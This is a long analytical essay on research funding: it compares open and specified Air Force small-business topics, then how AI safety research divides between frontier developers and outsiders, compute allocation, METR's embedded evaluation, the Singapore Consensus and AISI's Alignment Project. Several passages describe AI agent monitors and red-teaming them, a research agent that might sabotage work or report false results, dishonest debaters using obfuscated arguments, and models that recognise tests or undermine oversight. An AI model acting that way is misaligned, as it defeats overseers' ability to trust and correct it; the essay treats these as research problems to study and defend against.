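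Winning in a less specific topic raised a firm's chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning in a tightly specified one, or 5.8 points after adjusting for the firms' characteristics. Patents from the less specific topics were also more original, and later patents cited them more often. This evidence is useful because the firms in the two groups were very similar and competed in the same programme. It is weaker on military contracts, which the Air Force presumably cares about most. The difference in contracts was uncertain, and was within the margin of error after the adjustments. There was no clear difference in venture capital.

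Finally, the team looked at 507 firms in the open competition that had already applied for specified topics under the traditional programme before 2018. Even among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was too small to distinguish from zero after adjustments.

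Firms can also differ in unrecorded ways, such as their founders' ambition. Under the most pessimistic assumptions the team considered, these differences would account for about half of the open competition's advantage in contracts and venture capital. Together, the three checks make it unlikely that differences in who applied explain the whole advantage, though they may well explain part of it for venture capital.

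### Finding a customer

The two competitions differed in more than the wording of their topics, because a firm with an open award was also supposed to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy its product. That search could lead to contracts even for a firm that had started from a specified topic. The comparison between looser and tighter specified topics avoids this problem, but it showed a clear benefit only for patents. The evidence that openness itself leads to better inventions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to more military sales.

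Most of the open rounds also offered matching funds. If a winner raised money from investors or another part of the government, the Air Force might add to it at the prototype stage, which gave investors an extra reason to put money in. Howell and colleagues conclude that open awards attracted venture capital even without this offer. When they left out investments that the Air Force had matched, the effect was still about 9 points. But some of the remaining investors may have hoped for matching funds that never came. The first two open topics did not offer matching, but they included only 235 firms, and the estimate for them, 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 19 either way, is too imprecise to show whether open awards attracted venture capital without the offer.

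The researchers' explanation is that firms knew of useful technologies the Pentagon had not thought to ask for, much as Polanyi would have expected. A startup that won an award could then show investors that a very large customer was interested. Their best-known example is Anduril, which makes military software and hardware. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril was exceptional, though, and it is hard to know how much the small award contributed to its success.

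Another example shows a weakness in how the study measured adoption. Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The award's three-month project can hardly have been the main reason for a contract signed about two months later. The comparison at the award line should cancel out such coincidences on average. But the study counts any later military contract worth over $50,000 as adoption, even if it doesn't involve the technology that won the award. It probably also misses firms that supplied their results to a larger contractor instead of selling directly to the Pentagon, which may be how a new aircraft coating would reach an aircraft.

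### Five drones and one battery

The study counts successful firms, but we can learn little from that count about whether they make up a good research portfolio. None of the study's outcomes measure whether the projects fitted together or filled a gap. Suppose ten open awards lead to five contracts, all for similar small drones, while ten specified awards lead to one contract, for the only battery that fits a particular missile. By the study's measure, the open awards did five times as well, although the Air Force might need the battery more than a fifth similar drone.

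The awards were also very small by defence standards, and the open topic asked for technologies with civilian uses. Its advantage was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry. A company that already sells drones or software can adapt them for the Air Force, but nobody makes missile guidance for civilian customers. The results are therefore weak evidence about how to organise a programme like Atlas or Future Combat Systems, where one firm's design depends on another's.

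Open topics can also make it harder to compare solutions. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) reports that, according to an official at the Department of Homeland Security, a specified topic can bring in several solutions to the same problem, so the agency can pick the best. An open topic will probably bring in only one for any particular problem. A customer that wants parallel development therefore has to name the problem, or hope that several firms happen to choose it.

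Congress was persuaded to require every part of the Pentagon with such a programme to hold at least one open competition a year from fiscal year 2023. According to the National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026), open topics have largely replaced specified ones at the Air Force. Smaller agencies have found them harder to use. Some received more proposals than they could review, or many that did not match their needs. A proposal that does not start from a known military need may also have no obvious buyer, even if the technology works.

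GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) found that five of 12 Pentagon organisations had written "open" topics as specific as their ordinary ones. The Pentagon revised its guidance in May 2025. Better evidence from other agencies may take a while, because GAO also found that the data on which firms eventually sold a product were too unreliable to compare the two kinds of topic. There should be time to collect it, since Congress renewed the programme in April 2026 until September 2031 (Cohen, Feldman and Stern, *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, 2026).

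### Naming a field but not a product

The study is evidence about how tightly a customer should specify solutions. It does not test whether the customer should have a strategy, because it did not compare firms that were given a strategy with firms that were not. A customer could reasonably decide that it needs cheaper defences against drones, explain how they must work with its existing radars, and still let firms propose any device that would do the job. The Pentagon's official priorities are even less specific, since each is only a field. The Air Force's two competitions were mostly at the extremes, since firms in one had to propose a specified product, such as a particular coating, while firms in the other could propose almost anything.

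The best evidence on approaches between specified and open topics comes from the less specific topics and from the Department of Energy. Howell had earlier found that the department's first-stage awards to small firms had strong positive effects on patents and venture capital. Its topics typically cover a whole part of the energy industry, such as solar hardware and software, and let the firm choose the product. This suggests that a customer can choose the field without losing the benefits of openness. But the department also gave a larger share of its awards to new firms than the Pentagon did, and Howell and colleagues point out that new firms accounted for much of the department's success.

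## Which AI safety research frontier developers and outsiders can each do

A funder that chooses a research field but lets others choose the projects needs to know who can work in that field. In AI safety, this depends on access as much as on skill. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have models that nobody else can study yet. They also have far more compute (the chips and running time needed to train and use AI) than outsiders, meaning universities, nonprofits, government institutes and smaller AI companies. But outsiders can more easily publish findings that embarrass a frontier developer, because they don't work for it.

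### Papers, people and money

Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the first two of them in 2026. A language model produced these figures by classifying nearly 56,000 papers from their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear. Of the 2,328 safety papers it found, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Only nine were about control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Safety researchers publish much of their work in reports and blog posts, so this count probably understates the amount of work on control.

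The papers are hard to divide between developers and outsiders. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, helped write 107 but led only 42. In 2026 about 16% of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth is coming from outside the established groups.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff instead, and estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of organisations that its author has admitted is incomplete, and it probably also misses many of the academics who write the conference papers. Counts of developers' publications are hard to compare because, as *How much of AI labs' research is safety* points out, an entry in DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to a blog post on the front page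 of OpenAI's or Anthropic's website.

Funding gives a rougher but useful picture. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. This implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

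Developers' spending is harder to see. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) cites accounts that put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $5.56 billion for the second quarter of that year. If half of this was for research and the July week was typical, Anthropic's safety research used compute worth about $670 million a year. One developer may therefore spend about as much on safety compute as all philanthropists gave to the field in 2024, though nobody outside the company knows which problems the compute went to.

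### What different projects need

Some projects need access to a developer's internal systems. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged transcripts afterwards, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. These figures cover only what the monitors caught. To learn what they missed, someone has to try to get harmful actions past the real monitors. Anthropic's staff can do that, and so can outsiders the company lets in. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems this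 way.

Other projects need a lot of compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research needs it in advance for experiments, and some needs it while a model is running, for example to monitor the model better. To find out whether a safety training method still works on very large models, researchers might have to train the same large model twice, with and without the method, and compare the results. A developer could afford this, and perhaps a government could, but almost certainly not a university.

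Grading developers requires independence but very little compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and used only public documents, so they could judge the companies' promises but not their conduct. A developer could have done the same work, but few people would have trusted the scores it gave itself and its rivals.

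Outsiders can do plenty of useful work without any of these things. With support from Coefficient Giving, Percy Liang of Stanford University created Cybench, a set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators now use it on frontier models before release, which requires access to those models, but Liang's team did not need that access to write the tests.

Projects that need both inside access and independence are the hardest to place. AP (2026) reported in November that METR, an independent group, had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic could have produced such an estimate alone, but it has a stake in how governments respond to the result.

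Once METR had published, people without any access could argue with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple formula, progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour, progress speeds up 2.1 times (4^0.55) with the same compute, and four times if the company also quadruples its research compute. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute, and that allowing for this cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Giving compute a larger role makes limits on research compute look like a more effective policy. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly disputes another of the company's estimates. Anthropic thought its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress,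 while Redwood, a safety nonprofit, guesses about five times.

### Gan's model of who gives up compute

A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from other uses. Gan's paper divides compute into capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and serving customers, with an assumed starting split of 50%, 5% and 45%. Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from serving customers or from capability research.

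The model covers the period between AI that can take over coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts, and assumes that total compute doubles every six months. With the starting split, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries a 25% chance.

Three relationships do most of the work. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share lowers the pace to 71% of what it would have been. The period then lasts about four months longer, because total compute keeps growing. Customers' benefit also rises with the square root of their compute. And the speed of safety learning, compared with the starting split, is

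½ + ½√(s / 5%),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning therefore needs no dedicated compute. For example, a developer learns something just by studying the models its customers use.

At any moment the danger is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger from using models of the current capability, k is the danger from each step to a stronger model, and S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the total hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving H would lower the chance to 50%. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step, but also exposes people to the current models for longer.

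Gan then imagines a regulator that wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe. It will let customers lose at most 11.5% of the benefit they would have had during the period, and it will not delay any milestone by more than 12 months, in case a rival overtakes. These are some of the results:

| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
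| Customers pay, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, more safety early | 50% | over a third at first, later 5% | the rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, fixed shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

In the second plan, customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of their benefit, since √(35.2/45) is 0.885. Safety compute nearly triples, but safety learning speeds up by only about 36%. Customers lose as much under the third plan, but it does better because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Compute is also scarcer and models are weaker early on, so customers give up less then.

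The last plan, slowing capability research, makes sense only if customers could not use the compute that becomes free once that research is finished, because they would then lose little by its finishing late. If they could use all of it, they would lose much more from the delay, and should give up some of their compute instead. With the starting split, the better choice changes from slowing research to taking compute from customers when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute at the end.

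Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. This sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use, if capability research starts with more than 64% of the total. The company's accounts imply that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the other 73% includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research may have received less than 64%.

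The answer also depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. In every case Gan tried, developers should take compute from customers if extra compute loses its value to them more slowly than a square root implies, and from capability research if it loses value faster. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking compute from customers. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the modelled period does. In a version where it continues, a plan much like the second one leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

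The argument for spending on safety early is more convincing than any of the percentages, because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly how dangerous AI is. It could still fail if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. Gan also treats safety research as one activity inside one developer, so the model can help decide how much compute to use and when, but not which projects to use it on.

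Any rule about compute shares would need an agreed way to tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic counted compute that helped both equally as capability, so its 6% figure for safety is cautious. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count ambiguous work as capability, so that companies cannot escape a limit by relabelling it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip time, user, model and data behind each job. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

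### Work that each side neglects

A developer can earn back the cost of safety research that makes its products more reliable. It has less financial reason to study dangers that may be years away or that would mostly hurt people other than its customers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and that their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described open research questions. These findings fit the financial incentives, but the field is also young and may not have the answers yet.

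Developers also have reasons to keep bad results private. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trained a model can be relevant to the model's risks and also valuable to rivals. But the same secrecy can hide embarrassing findings, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or concealing bad results. Companies once shared more. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information on the design, training and data of GPT-3, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes.

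A third problem is that rivals benefit from published safety research without paying for it. Suppose a method for detecting dishonest models would save each of five developers $20 million. If it cost $50 million, none would pay for it alone, but they could gain by sharing the cost. Similarly, no chipmaker would pay alone for a better etching machine. If the method cost $150 million, all five developers together would still turn it down, because it would save them only $100 million in total. It might still be well worth having, because most of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on the public.

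Outsiders also have reasons to choose less useful research. A university group usually studies a model it can download or rent, which is often smaller than the best ones, and developers may have replaced that model before the paper appears, especially as development speeds up. A researcher with a one-year grant will sensibly choose a problem that can produce a paper within the year. Repeating a careful test on every new model might be more useful, but journals and conferences seldom reward it. Interpretability may have so many papers partly because researchers can do much of it on small models.

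Outsiders may also share a funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving says it and its main partner, Good Ventures, provide a large share of AI safety philanthropy. It admits it was slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable. A wrong assumption by a funder that large could affect many separate projects at once, as the Army's weight limit did.

### METR at Anthropic

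On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the material available to the six.

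Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

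According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access to see how a model was trained, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement does not fully meet that standard, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding the arrangement. Independence is also a problem in all three tiers, because Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

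The scheme is still a large improvement on testing a finished product from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded evaluators will also monitor figures such as the company's division of compute. Until then, the public has to rely on the company's own report of the 6% figure.

But these arrangements are for evaluators, who check what a developer has done, so they do not help a professor with an idea for a better training method. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have given it access and free use of their models for research. Most researchers do not have such arrangements. When Anthropic made its announcement, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators.

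### Where an extra grant would do most

Coefficient Giving argues that outsiders need more money and more kinds of donor. Policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political setting, and many organisations don't want most of their income to come from one source. Coefficient Giving says it can usually point other donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. That multiple deserves some scepticism, because Coefficient Giving is judging its own grants and wants other donors to join it. As evidence that such grants work, it cites its support for Redwood Research's early work on control. This example is more persuasive, because a separate institution, the UK government's AI Security Institute, decided the work was worth continuing.

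The opposite case, for doing safety research mostly inside developers, is that their researchers can study a model while it is still in training and ask the people training it to change something the same week. This advantage may grow as AI does more of the research, because whoever has the best unreleased models and the most chips will then also have the best research assistants. In Anthropic's July sample, safety accounted for about 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI, twice its overall share.

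This is a strong argument for letting developers do the work that needs internal access or huge experiments, but it doesn't show that donors should pay for it. Anthropic's compute cost about $61 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so a $10 million grant would cover about four hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a commentator estimated METR's budget at $5 million a year, so the same grant would fund METR for two years. Donors also can't get independent findings by funding research inside developers, however good the researchers are. They will therefore usually achieve more by funding outsiders to check developers and to study neglected problems that need little compute. Governments, unlike donors, can require developers to spend more themselves.

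### No Pentagon for AI safety

Defence firms do research hoping to sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's offices often disagree about what to buy, but a firm with a good product at least knows who the customer is.

AI safety has no such customer. Donors pay for much of the outside research but have no models to use it on. Developers can use the results, but each can wait for someone else to fund the work. METR takes no money from AI companies and depends on individual donors, foundations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This protects its independence, but it also means its income does not depend on whether developers act on its findings.

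Developers do sometimes buy safety work for their own use. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, for example, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Laws can also create demand. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to having independent auditors assess their controls, though Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research. These measures may support a market for audits, but audits mostly check existing safeguards and do not fund the development of better ones.

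A list of priorities for AI safety therefore offers no prospect of a sale, which is why defence firms read the Pentagon's lists. Even a free result can be expensive to adopt. Suppose a university invents a better monitor for AI agents and gives it away, but running it would add 2% to a developer's compute bill. For Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, that would have been about $110 million, far more than most research grants. The company would have had to pay this itself, while rivals that didn't run the monitor avoided the expense.

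## Shared agendas and funds for AI safety research

A priority list for AI safety cannot guarantee researchers a buyer for their work, but a funder can offer grants for research on the listed priorities. The Singapore Consensus is an agenda with no funding attached, while the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had £27 million to fund work on its agenda.

### The Singapore Consensus

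On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should study. A planning committee of eight, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had prepared a draft based on an international report on AI safety and existing research agendas. *Singapore Consensus* (2025) explains that participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and that the organisers aimed to keep the points of broad agreement. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from several governments' safety institutes, and from Chinese universities and laboratories.

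The document sorted technical research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it and verifying that it works as intended. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. The boundaries are loose. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if engineers count it as part of the system, and to control if they don't.

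A second meeting, in May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, and a committee of 14 oversaw a new edition that July. Misuse of AI had grown, and the organisers concluded that preventing harm was not enough. They turned "societal resilience" from a subsection of control into a fourth area, which includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They also singled out three priorities. The first was preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, and limiting the damage. The second was the safety of models that anyone can download. These were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and users can remove their safeguards. The third was finding tests and controls that still work when a model recognises a test or undermines oversight.

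These choices are sensible but broad. Together they refer to all four areas, and a separate note lists urgent research under seven policy headings, from cyberattacks to mental health. Someone working in almost any part of AI safety could read all this without changing what they work on, just as a satellite maker could with the Pentagon's ten priorities.

The Consensus is therefore weak as a guiding strategy. It names three priorities but otherwise does little ranking. It assigns no work, has no research budget and sets no targets for measuring progress. The organisers hope it will inform funders, but the summary of the 2026 edition mentions no project that began because of the first edition, and it is hard to find one elsewhere. Counting projects that match the agenda would not show whether it had influenced research, because the 2025 draft drew on agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind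 and AISI. A topic that Anthropic studies, for example, may be on the list because it was already on Anthropic's agenda.

The Consensus may still be useful for diplomacy. American and Chinese researchers helped write a single description of the problem, and it identifies research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The 2026 edition also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use them.

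### The missing parts of a safety case

AISI's alignment team began by asking what a developer would have to show before anyone should trust a very capable AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for an AI more capable than the people checking it.

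In a 2025 post about its agenda, UK AISI proposed to sketch such arguments anyway, mark the gaps and turn them into problems that specialists in other fields could solve. The team reasoned that the most useful project often depends on what everyone else is doing. Researchers who can't see how the problems fit together tend to choose ones that are elegant or easy to test. A safety case used this way is an overall concept, like the design of Atlas.

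Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked through the example of an AI company that uses an AI agent for research. The agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days, so nobody can check every answer thoroughly.

The company therefore trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and the training rewards the systems accordingly. Each debater can pick out a doubtful step in its opponent's argument and demand the details, until only a small question is left for the judge. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The sketch has four main claims:

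| What the developer must show | What is missing or still difficult |
|---|---|
| The AI has learned to debate about as well as it can | A way to detect an AI that avoids good strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
| An AI that debates well gives honest answers nearly all the time | Rules under which a lie cannot win by being too complicated to refute, and human judges who are right often enough |
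| The AI stays honest in use | Continued training that keeps up with new situations |
| Its remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm | Secure isolation for a research agent, and a much stronger argument for riskier uses |

Researchers from different fields can work on different problems in the table. People who study how neural networks learn might solve the first problem, while complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, might find better rules for the debate. Cognitive scientists know more than either group about human judges. AISI thought most of the theoretical problems could be tackled separately, and that the existing problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists.

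*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases often justify a system after its developer has built it. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which is largely about how to train the system. But Buhl and colleagues agree that nobody could yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

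### £27 million and 60 projects

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. It groups its research questions by discipline, so an economist can go straight to the ones about economics.

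*Fonds d'alignement* (2025), a call for proposals from CIFAR, a Canadian partner, lists eleven areas, ranging from cryptography, complexity theory and game theory to cognitive science, interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for proofs of when people or weaker AI systems can and can't supervise stronger ones. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* concerns how a model can do well on its training tasks and still act unsafely elsewhere. Applicants could also propose problems that AISI had not listed.

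By February 2026 the funders included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

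Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing resources and regular advice from an AISI researcher. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects AISI chose, and that it wanted to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

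The grants reached people outside the usual AI safety groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could make AI systems behave well, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists recipients from management science and statistics. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four Canadian researchers have funded projects.

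AISI thus chose the questions and controlled most of the selection, while researchers chose how to answer them. The agenda came with funding, which gave researchers a reason to follow it. AISI also requires grant recipients to report progress against agreed measures and attend regular meetings, so it can at least notice when a project is failing.

Correcting the agenda itself is harder with only one round of grants. AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year. In June, several leaders of its alignment team had announced they were leaving to start a nonprofit, Resolution. Soon after it began, Strategic Computing also lost the people who had shaped its plan. Whatever the reason for the delay, researchers who spent a year learning about these problems may have to look elsewhere for their next grant.

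### Following one gap to a funded paper

The second row of the safety case mentions lies that are too complicated to refute, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument with a flaw that neither debater could find in a reasonable time. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why.

Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on a new form of debate that should prevent this, but only if the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting steps don't change it. AISI researchers also argued that any useful method must work when the checker can question a person but has no formula for that person's judgement. Many famous results about checking computations don't meet this requirement, because they need the whole computation written out mathematically.

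Three cryptographers at MIT took up this requirement in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which quotes it, cites the debate sketch and acknowledges the Alignment Project's support. They remove the second debater because debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one is truthful.

Suppose an AI judges a long contract by answering 10,000 small questions that a lawyer could also answer, and its verdict would be the same even if 5% of the answers were wrong. The AI first commits to all its answers with a kind of digital fingerprint, so it cannot change them later, and proves that the verdict follows from them. If the verdict is false, more than 500 answers must be wrong. A lawyer who checks 40 answers at random has about an 87% chance of finding a wrong one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and one who checks 80 has about a 98% chance.

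The method wouldn't work for a contract that a single bad clause could ruin, because the lawyer would probably miss that clause. Other researchers had already proved that no method of this kind can work efficiently for every computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people the same question could make many tasks more stable, but they leave it to others to identify which real tasks qualify. The checker also needs a description of the procedure the AI is supposed to follow, which rules out tasks that nobody knows how to do.

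So the safety case has a documented, though imperfect, link to a funded result. The paper avoids the missing piece instead of supplying it, and relies on a similar assumption about stability. Kalai had also worked for years on how a weak computer can check a powerful one, so the group might have studied something like this anyway. But the paper gives AISI's requirement as a reason for its choice of problem, which is better evidence of influence than GAO had when it counted defence projects that matched the Pentagon's priorities.

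*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at two American universities and Google DeepMind, improved the debate itself. In its version, the second debater can either challenge one step of the argument or win by showing that the whole argument is too fragile.

For example, suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. The first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and challenging one of the 66 at random will expose a false statement about a quarter of the time. Repeating the debate makes it very likely that a false statement will be exposed. If the first debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn it, and the second debater can win by pointing this out.

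The earlier protocol guaranteed honest answers only on average, and the winning reply to a dishonest debater could depend in complicated ways on that debater's strategy. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so extending debate to less stable problems will require using some knowledge of how people judge. A funder could add research on how to do that to the next agenda.

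These are theorems, and the first row of the safety case is still missing. Honest debate is of little use if training never gets an AI to play the best strategy. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out a further gap, which is that an AI could debate honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

Some of the funded work is more practical. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving jointly paid for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines a way of teaching models good behaviour before their final stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on related methods, so the paper is an outside check on an approach that developers might use.

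### A smaller fund from industry

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The money came from developers and philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2024, the Forum reported that a separate organisation was administering the fund and that the first call for proposals concerned ways to evaluate what frontier models can do and what risks they pose.

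A later round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One project tests how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems, and another tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

The average grant was somewhat smaller than the Alignment Project's, and the fund had a narrower aim. It mostly paid for tests of dangerous abilities, which developers need when they decide whether to release a model. Developers are more likely to use such results than a theorem about debate. But a fund built around their immediate needs will probably pay for less work on problems they don't yet have.

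### Recruiting like Vannevar Bush

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay published on 2 August 2026, argues that AI safety must quickly turn from a "community" into an "industry", and takes the Manhattan Project as its model. In 1941 British scientists reported that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons. The head of the American uranium committee locked the report in his safe, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States and press people to read it. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran wartime research, then obtained money and authority from President Roosevelt and personally recruited senior scientists, who brought in many others.

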